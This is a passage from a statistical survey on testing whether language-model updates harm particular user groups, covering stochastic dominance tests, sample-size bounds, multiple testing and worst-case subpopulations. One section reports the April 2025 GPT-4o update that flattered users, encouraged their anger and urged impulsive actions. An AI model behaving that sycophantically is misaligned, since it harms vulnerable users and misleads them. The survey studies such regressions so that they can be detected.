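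The study covers one simulator and one main run of the language-model editor. Zhu and Chang report average revenue but not its distribution in each market or at each inventory level, so their results cannot show whether any edited policy satisfies conditional dominance.

### Languages and dialects

Updates can also affect groups of users differently. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared base models with their post-trained versions in 101 languages. They tested whether each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would be right half the time. The table averages results for the largest model from each of six families, and its last column divides the drop in accuracy by the base model's margin over guessing.

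| Languages, by amount of web text | Base | Post-trained | Loss in points | Loss as share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (7 languages) | 97.85% | 94.51% | 3.3 | 7% |
| High (38) | 93.86% | 89.94% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Medium (20) | 83.21% | 79.00% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Low or none (36) | 65.31% | 62.53% | 2.8 | 18% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that post-training hurts languages with little text most. These languages lose the largest share of their margin over guessing, but the fewest percentage points. The average hides no regression here, because accuracy fell in all four groups. The comparison also mixes the effect of training with that of formatting, since the post-trained models received the sentences inside a chat template and the base models did not. A model that does worse on this grammar test may still give more useful answers in the same language.

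For *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 287 requests, each in Standard American English and several other varieties of English, and followed 10 series of open models through each stage of post-training. The replies moved towards Standard English for almost everyone. They then compared how direct preference optimisation had changed the probabilities of two versions of the same reply, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English. After adjusting for how likely each version already was, they found that training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all 10 series.

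Kou and colleagues' preregistered analysis was less clear, with a confidence interval above zero in only two of the 10 series. If the finding is right, though, a test on the replies could easily miss it, because nearly all the replies were in Standard English. The finding also isn't a difference in reward, since speakers of a dialect may not want a chatbot to imitate it.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) gave models messages in African American English and in Standard English and measured which personality traits and jobs the models associated with the speaker. They found that three methods of preference training barely changed the hidden associations of Llama 3 8B. Their scores don't measure the quality of the answers that the speaker receives.

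A test of groupwise dominance requires the distribution of a common reward for each user group before and after an update, and none of the three studies reports these distributions. To obtain them, researchers would have to score the old and new models' answers to the same requests from each group. A later section takes up the separate question of whether a difference between groups is unfair.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

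In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automatic evaluations had generally looked good and a small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it relied on the positive user data despite the testers' doubts.

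The trial looked at aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers and usage. Comparing results by group, for instance by separating people who sought emotional advice from people who wanted help with code, might not have caught the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes it to too much weight on short-term feedback, and people in distress may also give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. If they did, the new model could have dominated the old one on thumbs-up ratings in every group while harming some users. OpenAI published no ratings by group, so we can't tell whether such a comparison would have revealed the problem.

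OpenAI also reports that several changes each looked beneficial when tested alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. Each change can dominate the old model when tested separately even if the combination does not. The developer therefore needs to compare the combined model with the old one in each context it wants to protect.

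## How much data each requirement needs

A developer who wants to know whether an update has harmed a group of users must score enough of the old and new models' answers to that group's requests. A few thousand scored responses can be enough to compare the models' score distributions pooled across all groups, but comparing them within every group can take millions. For single prompts, even an unlimited log may not be enough to tell whether the update did harm.

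### Estimating a reward distribution

A developer never sees a policy's true cumulative curve F(t). They see a sample of responses, and from it they compute the empirical curve, the share of sampled responses that scored at most t. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, named after the three statisticians who published it in 1956, limits the difference between the two. For n independent responses, the probability that the true curve is more than ε above the empirical curve at any threshold is at most e^(−2nε²), provided this bound is no more than one half. Setting it equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for n gives

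n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the required n is 2.996/0.0008, or about 3,745 responses. If 14% of them are wrong answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is at most 16%, and the same two-point margin applies at every other reward threshold simultaneously. The bound holds for any reward distribution. Halving the margin ε quadruples n to about 14,980, but halving the error probability δ adds fewer than 900 responses.

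With 100 groups there are 100 curves, and the bound on each may fail. To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, the developer can allow each bound a failure probability of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. Each group then needs ln(2,000)/0.0008, or about 9,500 responses. That is only 2.5 times as many as a single curve needs, because the count grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, but the 100 groups together need about 950,000.

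This assumes that the developer draws 9,500 responses from each group. If they instead sample traffic at random and the rarest group sends 0.1% of requests, they need about 9.5 million responses to get 9,500 from that group on average, and nearly 9.7 million to have a 95% chance of getting at least 9,500.

These counts also treat the reference policy's curve as known. If the developer estimates it from a sample too, the two errors combine. A cautious developer can give each curve half of the error and half of the failure probability, which takes ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 responses per policy for one pooled comparison. The large-sample theory of two independent samples gives a lower figure. When the two policies have the same distribution, an estimated gap above 0.02 occurs less than 5% of the time if

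1/n_new + 1/n_ref ≤ 1/3,745.

Two samples of about 7,490 responses each satisfy this. A sample of 4,160 new responses and a log of 37,450 reference responses also satisfy it, so a developer with a long record of the old model needs few extra new responses to make up for not knowing its curve exactly. The log must have the same context mix as the new sample, or a Simpson reversal can make the comparison misleading.

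| Comparison, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 | Responses from the new policy, reference known | Responses from each policy, both estimated |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled distribution | 3,745 | 7,490 |
| 100 groups, equal samples | 950,000 | 1.9 million |
| 100 groups, random traffic, rarest group 0.1% | 9.5 million | 19 million |

An error of 0.02 is too large to detect changes in rare harms. The chatbot in the first section leaked private data in 1 response out of 10,000, and its successor in 3 out of 10,000. The two curves differ by 0.0002 at that threshold, a hundredth of the allowed error. A test of the leak rate alone, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 62,000 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Testing for the same change separately in each of 100 groups would take 6.2 million responses from each version, and more to correct for running 100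 tests.

### Looking for regressions

The developer needs different statistical tests to check whether the data show a regression and whether they show dominance. A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the developer keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence against it, but failing to reject it isn't evidence for it.

To look for regressions, the developer takes dominance as the null hypothesis. *PySDTest* (Lee and Whang, 2024) describes software for the standard tests. The basic test measures the largest amount by which the new policy's empirical curve lies above the reference's, and compares it with what chance would produce if the two policies had the same distribution, which is the case of dominance hardest to tell apart from a violation. One way to estimate the effect of chance is to combine the two samples, draw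 two new samples from the combined data, compute the largest gap again, and repeat this many times. The developer rejects dominance if the actual gap is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

Suppose the reference gives wrong answers 20% of the time in some group and the new policy 30%. With 50 responses from each, a test of the wrong-answer rate at the 5% level detects this regression only about 31% of the time. A developer who treated a nonsignificant result as proof of safety would release the new policy the other 69% of the time, even though it gives 50% more wrong answers in that group.

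In the job-training data discussed earlier, for example, Delgado and Escanciano's finding about average earnings had a p-value of 0.028. When they tested dominance at every age on the same 722 men, the p-value was 0.537, so they could not reject it. If the loss in average earnings is real, dominance is false and the test failed to detect that. Delgado and Escanciano point out that the two results do not contradict each other.

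Analysts often treat a failure to reject dominance as confirmation of it. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2016) call this "simply wrong" in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*. Lee and Whang conclude that daily returns on the S&P 500 index dominate those on Bitcoin in the second order, but their tests cannot support this because their software does not test the null hypothesis of non-dominance.

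### Certifying dominance

A developer who wants evidence that the new policy dominates must take non-dominance as the null hypothesis and reject it. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) explains how this differs from rejecting dominance, using a scale of three outcomes like the coding assistant's scores of 0, 1 and 2. Only the gaps at thresholds 0 and 1 matter, because every score is at most 2. One clearly positive gap is enough to reject dominance, but rejecting non-dominance requires both gaps to be clearly negative. If one gap is clearly negative and the other is near zero, the developer can reject neither hypothesis.

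Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh proposed a test in 1994 that divides the improvement at each threshold by its standard error and uses only the smallest ratio. The developer certifies dominance if this ratio exceeds 1.645, the usual cut-off for a one-sided 5% test. Candidate X from the first section gave wrong answers 10% of the time and scored 1 or less 60% of the time, compared with 20% and 70% for the reference. If samples of 200 responses per policy show exactly these shares, the ratios are 2.83 and 2.11, and X passes. With 100 responses per policy, the ratios are 2.00 and 1.49, and X fails. To give X a 90% chance of passing, the developer needs about 400 responses from each policy.

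This works because the scale has few values and the reference earns each of them fairly often. For continuous rewards, no useful test of dominance over the full range exists. Suppose the new policy dominates, and alter it so that once in a million responses it earns a reward so low that the reference does that badly even more rarely. The altered version does not dominate, but in 99% of samples of 10,000 responses the rare event never happens and the two versions produce the same data. Any test's probabilities of certifying the two versions therefore differ by at most one percentage point. A valid 5% test certifies the altered version at most 5% of the time, so it certifies the dominating policy at most 6% of the time. If the bad reward comes once in a billion responses, that limit falls to almost exactly 5%, which the developer could match by ignoring the data and certifying 5% of policies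 at random. Berger proved this in 1988 for one sample and a known distribution, and Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues note that it extends easily to two samples.

Scores of 0, 1 and 2 avoid the problem only in contexts where the reference sometimes fails. If the reference never gives a wrong answer in some context, a policy that gives one wrong answer in a billion there does not dominate it, and no finite sample can rule out an error rate that low.

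Davidson and Duclos therefore restrict the claim to a range of outcomes that leaves out the tails, where the data are too thin, drawing partly on ethical arguments from research on poverty. For a language model, this excludes the lowest scores, where the most severe harms are. A developer who certifies dominance between the 5th and 95th percentiles has learned nothing about the leaks in the chatbot example.

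Another obstacle is that a policy identical to the reference satisfies the weak definition of dominance but passes certification at most 5% of the time. Most updates leave many contexts nearly unchanged, so a developer needs some tolerance, such as certifying that F_new(t) is at most F_ref(t) + 0.04 at every threshold. With a known reference, 3,745 responses and the error bound of 0.02, an unchanged policy then passes at least 95% of the time. The margin also solves the tail problem, since differences smaller than 0.04 no longer count. But it would let leaks increase from 1 in 10,000 to 400 in 10,000, so the developer must test severe harms separately with a much smaller margin.

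Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues measure how far a pair of distributions is from dominance by the share of ranks at which the new outcome is worse. For candidate Y, which gave wrong answers 30% of the time against the reference's 20%, the share is 10%, since Y's outcome is worse between the 20th and 30th percentiles. In one of their examples, the old outcomes are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new ones are normal with mean 0.337 and standard deviation 1.5. The new mean is higher, but the new outcomes are worse across the lowest 25% of ranks. They provide tests that can establish that the share is below a chosen limit. The share stays the same when a developer relabels the rewards without changing their order, which makes it suitable for learned rewards. But it ignores how much worse the outcomes are, so a catastrophe in 1% of cases counts the same as a trivial loss in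 1% of cases.

### Testing many groups at once

Testing each group separately for regressions can produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 100 groups, each at the 5% level, and nothing has changed in any of them. On average five groups will show a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is 99.4% if the tests are independent. The developer can test each group at the 0.05% level or use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, as Xu and Wu did. At the 0.05% level, the observed gap in a group must be about 60% larger before the developer can flag it.

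Certifying that the new policy dominates in every group needs no such correction. The null hypothesis is that the policy fails to dominate in at least one group. Suppose group 37 is such a group. The developer makes a false claim only if all 100 tests pass, and the test for group 37 passes at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other 99 tests to pass can only lower the probability of a false claim. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and the smallest-ratio test above applies the same reasoning to thresholds.

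This protection makes it hard to certify a better policy. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect. If the new policy dominates in all 100 groups and each group's test has 90% power, all 100 independent tests pass with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. For a 90% chance that all of them pass, each test needs 99.9% power. In a simple comparison at one threshold, 99.9% power takes about 2.6 times as many responses per group as 90% power. If one group is unchanged and the developer allows no margin, the chance of certifying all the groups is at most 5%, whatever the sample size.

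A developer might instead publish a list of the groups in which the new policy has passed. Each entry is then a separate claim, so the tests again need a correction for multiple comparisons. Without it, if the policy changed nothing in 20 groups, tests at the 5% level would wrongly list one of them on average.

### Contexts on a continuous scale

Some contexts are numbers, such as a user's months of programming experience, and few users share exactly the same value. Bugni, Canay and Kim (2026), in *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points*, propose a test for one chosen value, called the target point. A developer could use it to test dominance for users with three months of experience.

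1. Collect independent samples of scored responses from the new policy and the reference, with each user's experience recorded.
2. Keep the responses from the users whose experience is closest to three months, for example the nearest 70 from each policy.
3. Draw the two empirical curves from these 140 responses and find the largest amount by which the new policy's curve lies above the reference's. This is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
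4. Draw 140 random numbers between 0 and 1, split them into two sets of 70, and compute the same statistic. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile as the critical value.
5. Reject dominance at three months if the statistic from the data is larger than the critical value.

The critical value depends only on the number of neighbours from each policy, so the developer can compute it before seeing any rewards. With 70 neighbours from each policy, it is 0.20. If wrong answers rose from 20% to 50%, as in group B of the running example, the observed gap would exceed 0.20 roughly nine times in ten. If they rose from 20% to 30%, it would do so less than one time in ten.

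The test assumes that the reward distribution at nearby contexts approaches the distribution at the target as the contexts get closer, so that users with two or four months of experience can stand in for those with three. Earlier tests at target points also required continuous rewards, but this one works with discrete rewards such as ratings and pass/fail scores. For these, its default critical value is conservative, which makes regressions harder to detect. Bugni and colleagues offer a smaller critical value for scales of about ten values or fewer. They also show that replacing their statistic with either of two common alternatives can cause too many false alarms when rewards are discrete.

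Collecting more data brings the neighbours closer to the target, but it does not increase the power if the developer still uses 70 of them. Using more neighbours means including users who are further away. Bugni and colleagues recommend a number that grows with the square root of the sample size. By that rule, going from 70 neighbours to the 7,490 per policy in the table above would take more than 11,000 times as much data.

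Their method also assumes that the two samples are independent. If the developer runs both policies on the same prompts, the shared prompts make the rewards dependent, and the researchers expect this to change the critical value.

### Testing a whole range of contexts

Because a regression could occur at a context that the developer did not think to check, Delgado and Escanciano test the whole range at once. If dominance holds at every context, the running total of the gap described earlier never rises. Adding up this total once more then gives a concave curve, one that never bends upwards. The test statistic is the largest distance between the estimated curve and the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it.

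This method doesn't require choosing neighbours, but it needs both policies' rewards at the same context. A developer can get these by running both policies on every prompt. In one simulation, one outcome was higher than the other in half the contexts and lower by the same amounts in the other half, so the averages were equal. At the 5% level, the test detected the violation 66% of the time with 50 observations and 99% of the time with 150. The largest difference was two standard deviations of the noise, much more than a typical model update would cause.

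Other tests of a whole range estimate the gap at each context from a weighted average of nearby observations. *Testing Functional Inequalities* (Lee, Song and Whang, 2012) estimates a function this way and adds up only its positive parts. The method extends to dominance when the analyst assigned the treatment at random with a known probability, as in an A/B test where a coin toss decides which model answers. In a log of users' own choices, the developer must first estimate how likely each kind of user was to pick each model. Averaging nearby observations also works badly where there are few of them. According to Delgado and Escanciano, this is why an earlier test of this type missed the loss among the youngest men in the job-training data.

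Chang, Lee and Whang (2015) also test dominance directly between treated and untreated people over a range of contexts. Yang, Zhuang and Song (2026), in *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance via Copula Derivatives*, cite that test and Delgado and Escanciano's as the main benchmarks for their own method. A copula is a formula for how two quantities depend on each other, separate from how each is distributed. For each policy, Yang and colleagues estimate the distributions of context and reward from ranks, then fit several standard copulas and average them, giving more weight to those that fit better. The derivative of the fitted copula gives the reward distribution at every context, including contexts with few observations. The developer then looks for the largest gap between the policies' reward distributions over all contexts and rewards except the extremes.

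The method can use the whole sample to estimate each part of the curve only because it assumes a formula for how contexts relate. The true copula must be among the candidates, and the theory assumes continuous rewards, so it does not cover pass/fail scores. In simulations, the rate of false alarms was unreliable in small samples and depended on the candidate copulas. The method could also miss a regression confined to an unusual kind of user, because it fits a smooth formula that may suit everyone else. Delgado and Escanciano's test is the better choice when a developer can run both policies on the same prompts and the context is a single number.

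Consecutive observations can also depend on each other, for example when the same users return every day. Gonzalo and Olmo (2010) developed tests for such data in *Conditional Stochastic Dominance Tests in Dynamic Settings*. They also warn against adjusting for the context by regression and comparing the residuals. In their example, one outcome rises faster with the context than the other and dominates at every context. Subtracting each outcome's own dependence on the context leaves residuals with the same distribution, so comparing them would miss the dominance.

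### Prompts that appear only once

All these tests use data from similar contexts to draw conclusions about each one, because most prompts in a log appear only once. Without some assumption of similarity, a single response provides almost no information about its prompt.

Suppose the reference succeeds half the time on every prompt. If the new policy does too, it dominates the reference on every prompt. But the new policy might instead succeed 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half, where it is much worse than the reference. Suppose also that this split is arbitrary and no feature of the prompt reveals it. With one response per prompt, each new prompt gives a success with probability 0.5 in either case, independently of the others. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so no test can tell them apart, however many prompts are sampled.

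A second response to each prompt distinguishes the two cases. Both responses have the same outcome half the time if the success rate is 0.5 on every prompt, but 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) if it is 0.9 on some prompts and 0.1 on the rest. From 82% agreement, the developer would know that the success rate varies across prompts, but would need many more responses to find out which prompts have become worse.

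### Getting more from the data

In stratified sampling, the developer chooses how many prompts to take from each group instead of sampling in proportion to traffic. In the example above, this reduces the number of responses from 9.5 million to 950,000. Each prompt needs a group label before the policies run, and the developer must still search about 9.5 million requests to find 9,500 from the rarest group, so the saving is in generating and scoring responses. Equal samples are less efficient for the pooled comparison because the developer must reweight the results to match the traffic. With a 90/10 mix of two groups, the pooled estimate needs about 64% more responses for the same precision if the groups have similar curves.

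Repeated generation gives information about individual prompts. With the 50 answers per question that Xu and Wu collected, the error bound for one policy on one prompt is 0.17 at 95% confidence, so only large regressions can be detected. Reducing the bound to 0.02 would take 3,745 responses for that prompt, as many as for the whole pooled distribution. The results apply only to the tested prompts, and only if the settings match those used in deployment.

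Repeated responses to the same prompts are a poor substitute for new prompts when a developer wants to learn about a group. Suppose a developer generates 50 responses to each of 75 prompts, for a total of 3,750. If the success rate is 0.9 on half the prompts in the group and 0.1 on the rest, the estimated group average is only as precise as one from 116 prompts with a single response each. The formula for n assumes independent responses, so a developer who entered 3,750 would be far too confident. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data (2024)* notes a similar problem in economic surveys, where complex sampling designs can greatly affect standard errors.

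A third remedy is to group prompts by topic, language or type of user and test the average over each group. A gain on algebra can still mask a loss on geometry if both are in the same group, as in an earlier example. The developer should fix the groups before seeing the results, because otherwise they could, even by accident, draw the boundaries so that every loss falls in a group with a larger gain. Finer groups mask fewer losses but need much more data. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, which need about 12.7 million responses from the new policy for an error of 0.02.

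Partial pooling lets small groups borrow information from the others. The developer moves each group's estimate towards the average over all groups, and moves it further when the group has less data:

adjusted gap = B × (the group's own gap) + (1 − B) × (the average gap), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across groups, and s is the standard error of the group's own estimate. Suppose the new policy reduces wrong answers by 6 points on average and τ is 5 points. In a group with 50 responses per policy, the estimated gap is an increase of 10 points, with a standard error of 8. Then B = 25/(25 + 64) = 0.28, and the adjusted gap is 0.28 × 10 − 0.72 × 6, or about −1.5 points, which is a slight improvement instead of a regression. With 5,000 responses per policy, the standard error would be 0.8, B would be 0.975, and the adjusted gap would stay close to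 +10.

Over many groups, the adjusted estimates have smaller errors on average than the raw ones, provided that nothing known in advance sets any group apart and each group's true gap can be treated as a draw from the same distribution. Speakers of a rare dialect may violate this assumption, because the training data may have served them badly for a reason that doesn't affect the other groups. Partial pooling would then pull their estimate towards the majority's result and could hide the loss that the groupwise requirement is meant to prevent. The adjusted estimates are safer as a guide to where to collect more data. In the example, the small group's adjusted estimate still has an uncertainty of about 4 points, which leaves roughly a 36% chance that the group has become worse. The developer could draw several thousand new responses from that group and test them without using data from the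 others.

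## Changes in the context mix after deployment

After a developer tests an update on current traffic, the traffic changes. Non-work messages rose from 53% of ChatGPT's traffic to over 70% in about a year, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). An update that helped with non-work requests but harmed work requests could pass or fail a pooled comparison depending on the year it was tested.

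### Dominance under every mix

The new policy dominates the reference in every context if and only if it dominates it when outcomes are pooled under every context mix, provided both policies face the same mix.

The earlier proof that conditional dominance implies pooled dominance works for any context mix the policies share. Conversely, if pooled dominance holds under every such mix, it holds under the one that gives context c a share of 1 and all the others 0. The pooled gap under that mix is D_c(t), so dominance holds in c. Since c can be any context, conditional dominance follows.

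The converse does not depend on all traffic coming from a single context, which no real product has. Suppose D_c(t) = 0.3 in one context c, and let v be that context's share of traffic. Gaps in the other contexts cannot be below −1, so the pooled gap is at least 0.3v − (1 − v), which is positive once v exceeds 1/1.3, or about 77%. Smaller violations may need a more extreme mix. With a gap of 0.01, the share might have to exceed 99%.

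In the running example, if group B's share grows from 10% to w, the pooled gap at threshold 0 is

−0.1(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.4w − 0.1,

which is positive once w exceeds 25%. At threshold 1 the gap is 0.4w − 0.2, so dominance fails there only above 50%. Second-order dominance also fails above 25%, because the area under the curve up to 1 equals the wrong-answer rate. The mean is slower to react, and the new policy keeps the higher one until B's share reaches 37.5%. With B at 30%, for example, the new policy averages 1.16 against the reference's 1.10, but it gives wrong answers 22% of the time instead of 20%. A developer who watched only the average score would not notice.

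The pooled gap is linear in the shares, so a new policy that dominates under both the weekday mix and the weekend mix also dominates under every blend of the two. A developer who expects future traffic to be a blend of a few extreme mixes therefore needs to check dominance only under those mixes. After release, the developer can check whether traffic stays within that range by counting requests from each group, without scoring any answers.

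### Dominance for every large subpopulation

Conditional dominance protects against shifts that will probably never happen, such as traffic that comes only from the rarest group. A weaker requirement is dominance within every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of current traffic.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, define such subpopulations without naming any groups. A mix with shares q_c is a subpopulation of share a if today's mix splits into that mix, with weight a, and some other mix q′, with weight 1 − a:

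w_c = a q_c + (1 − a) q′_c for every context c.

A subpopulation can contain part of a group. For example, all of group B and a third of group A make up a subpopulation with 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 of the traffic, and B makes up 25% of that subpopulation.

The last term cannot be negative, so q_c is at most w_c/a, which is at most w_c/α when a is at least α. Conversely, any mix with q_c ≤ w_c/α for every c qualifies, because the remainder w_c − αq_c is never negative. The requirement therefore covers exactly the future mixes in which no context is more than 1/α times as common as it is today. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) gives the same 1/α limit in terms of density ratios.

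The worst of these mixes at a threshold t is the one with the largest pooled gap, Σ_c q_c D_c(t). We find it by sorting the contexts from the largest gap to the smallest and giving each its maximum share, w_c/α, until the shares add up to 1. The pooled gap is then the average gap over the worst α share of today's traffic, so the requirement holds exactly when this average is at most zero at every threshold. The worst subpopulation can differ between thresholds because the requirement covers every combination of subpopulation and threshold.

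When α = 1, the worst share is all of the traffic, so the requirement is pooled dominance. As α approaches 0, only the worst context counts, so the requirement becomes conditional dominance. With a finite list of groups, the requirement equals groupwise dominance when α is no larger than the smallest group's share, because each group is then a large enough subpopulation by itself.

| α | Largest share of B in a subpopulation | Worst average gap at 0 | Worst average gap at 1 | Requirement holds? |
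|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.06 | −0.16 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 20% | −0.02 | −0.12 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0 | −0.10 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 50% | +0.10 | 0 | No |
| 0.1 | 100% | +0.30 | +0.20 | No |

In the running example, the requirement holds for α as low as 0.4. This matches the earlier limit of 25% for group B, which is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times its current share. At α = 0.7, a category with 53% of traffic could grow to 76%, enough to cover a shift like ChatGPT's if the requests within each category kept their proportions.

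Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the smallest acceptable share as a certificate of robustness for a model's average loss. A developer could report the 0.4 in the same way, but the number depends on how finely they define the contexts. An earlier example split group A into algebra, where the new policy was much better than the reference, and geometry, where it was equal at threshold 0 and worse at threshold 1. If algebra and geometry each make up 45% of the traffic and B makes up 10%, the worst subpopulations include B first, then geometry, then algebra. The requirement then holds only down to α = 0.7, although the policies have not changed.

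Li and colleagues give a similar example with a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. They suggest choosing α based on the size of the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. If the developer wants to protect patients aged 50 or over of every recorded race, the smallest group is 5% of the data.

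### Distributionally robust optimisation

The average over a worst share is a standard tool in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to do well under the worst distribution in a chosen set. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) found in two examples with hidden subpopulations that, as the share α fell to 0, training moved from the model with the best average performance to the model that did best on its worst subpopulation.

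Duchi and colleagues wanted this protection for groups that the developer cannot identify, such as racial groups among loan applicants in the United States, where lenders generally may not ask about race. Their method changes the weights of contexts but keeps the distribution of outcomes within each context fixed. Earlier methods could reweight outcomes as well, which is too pessimistic because it treats outcomes that are bad by chance as a subpopulation. In the running example, the reference gives wrong answers 20% of the time in both groups. The worst 20% of its answers are all wrong, but its error rate is 20% in every mix of A and B.

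*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) makes the same distinction between averaging the worst outcomes and averaging the worst contexts. Second-order dominance compares averages over the worst outcomes in the pool, so it gives no guarantee for subpopulations, even though the two kinds of average have similar formulas.

The worst average also has a form that avoids any search through subpopulations. It is the smallest value, over all numbers η, of

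η + (1/α) Σ_c w_c max(0, D_c(t) − η).

In the running example, at α = 0.4 and threshold 0, η = −0.1 gives −0.1 + 2.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0, as in the table. No other η gives a lower value. To show that the requirement holds at that threshold, a developer only needs to find one η with a result of 0 or less.

DRO usually limits the loss itself, whereas dominance limits the change from a reference, so the two can disagree. Suppose a reference policy fails on 60% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones, and a new model fails on 50% and 20%. The new model is better under DRO with small α because its worst failure rate is lower. But it violates conditional dominance because users with easy tasks see twice as many failures.

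*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) is the closest match to the requirement here. It estimates the average effect of a treatment in the worst-affected subpopulation of share α. If the treatment is the switch to the new policy and the outcome is whether the score is at most t, the average effect in context c is D_c(t), so the method applies at each threshold.

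The method was tested on survey data about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2009, enrolment raised the chance that someone had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks, and the average effect was significant at the 99% level. In the worst subpopulation that made up 80% of the sample, the effect was not significant. Over the following decade the average effect also lost significance, and the groups that had benefited most came to make up less of the population. The 2009 analysis had correctly shown that the effect was vulnerable to a change in the population, though the method could not predict what that change would be. The result relies on the assumption that 396 recorded characteristics account for who enrolled. In a second study, on whether Americans object more to spending on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor", the effect of the wording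 stayed significant in subpopulations as small as 20% of the sample.

Training a large model to do well on its worst subpopulation takes a lot of computation. According to Li and colleagues, the method of Duchi and colleagues must solve a problem with n² variables at every training step when there are n examples. Li and colleagues therefore evaluate finished models instead. They use part of the data to learn how the loss depends on the context, and the rest to average the worst α share of the predicted losses, correcting for prediction errors.

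*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies DRO to preference training for language models. The group mix can vary within a chosen total variation distance of the training mix. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares, so the move from 10% to 25% in the running example is a distance of 0.15. The method also guards against changes in the prompts and preferences within each group. Jian and Yang tested a model with 0.5 billion parameters after changing the mix of six groups. Protecting against changes in the mix alone raised the model's accuracy at telling the preferred answer from the rejected one from 76.2% to 76.8% in the worst group, and using all three protections raised it to 81.7%. On a model with 1 billion parameters, protecting against changes in the mix alone made no difference. The groups came from automatic clustering and the models were small, so this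 is only weak evidence that reweighting groups does little, even when the group mix is what changes.

### A bound from the mean and spread of gains

A developer may know little about an update beyond its average gain and how much the gain varies between tasks. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show what can be guaranteed from these two numbers. They study agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model.

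Let g be the new agent's expected reward on a task minus the old agent's, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across tasks. Take a subgroup S with share s, and let 1_S be 1 for tasks in S and 0 for all others. Then

average gain in S − μ = Cov(g, 1_S)/s.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, here σ√(s(1 − s)). The average gain in S is therefore at least μ − σ√((1 − s)/s). This lower limit rises with s, so for every subgroup of share w or more

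average gain in S ≥ μ − σ√((1 − w)/w).

The right side is positive if σ < μ√(w/(1 − w)).

With a mean gain of μ = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and w = 0.1, the square root is 1/3, so σ, the variation in gain between tasks, must be below 0.0167. The limit on σ is 0.05 for subgroups that hold at least half of the tasks and 0.005 for subgroups of 1%.

No weaker condition on μ and σ alone would be enough. Suppose a tenth of the tasks gain nothing and the rest gain 0.0556 each. The mean gain is then 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.0167, which is exactly at the limit, and the average gain in that tenth is 0. For many updates, though, the condition is much stricter than necessary. In the running example, the mean reward rises by 0.30 in A and falls by 0.50 in B, so μ is 0.22 and σ is 0.24. The bound then guarantees a positive average gain only in subpopulations with more than 54% of the traffic,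 although the average gain is in fact positive in any subpopulation with more than 27%.

The standard deviation must describe real differences between tasks. If a developer runs each agent once per task and scores success as 1 and failure as 0, chance alone can give the measured gains a standard deviation of up to about 0.7, far above the limit of 0.0167. Running each agent twice on every task solves this. The noise in the two pairs of runs is independent, so the covariance between the gain in the first pair and the gain in the second estimates σ² without the noise.

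The bound is on average reward, so it does not establish dominance. A developer can apply it to the gaps instead by replacing g with −D_c(t) at each threshold. In the running example, this shows dominance only for subpopulations of 80% or more, while the exact cutoff is 40%.

Cai and colleagues also compare two limits on how much performance may change on tasks that the old agent usually completed. If the average absolute change is at most 0.02, a subgroup with a tenth of these tasks could still change by 0.2 on average. If the developer limits the average over the most-changed tenth to 0.02, no subgroup of that size or larger can change by more than 0.02 on average. Checking this stronger limit can take about 1/α times as many tasks, where α is the subgroup's share of tasks, so about ten times as many here. It also counts gains as changes, so it could block an update that makes no task worse.

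### Shifts outside these guarantees

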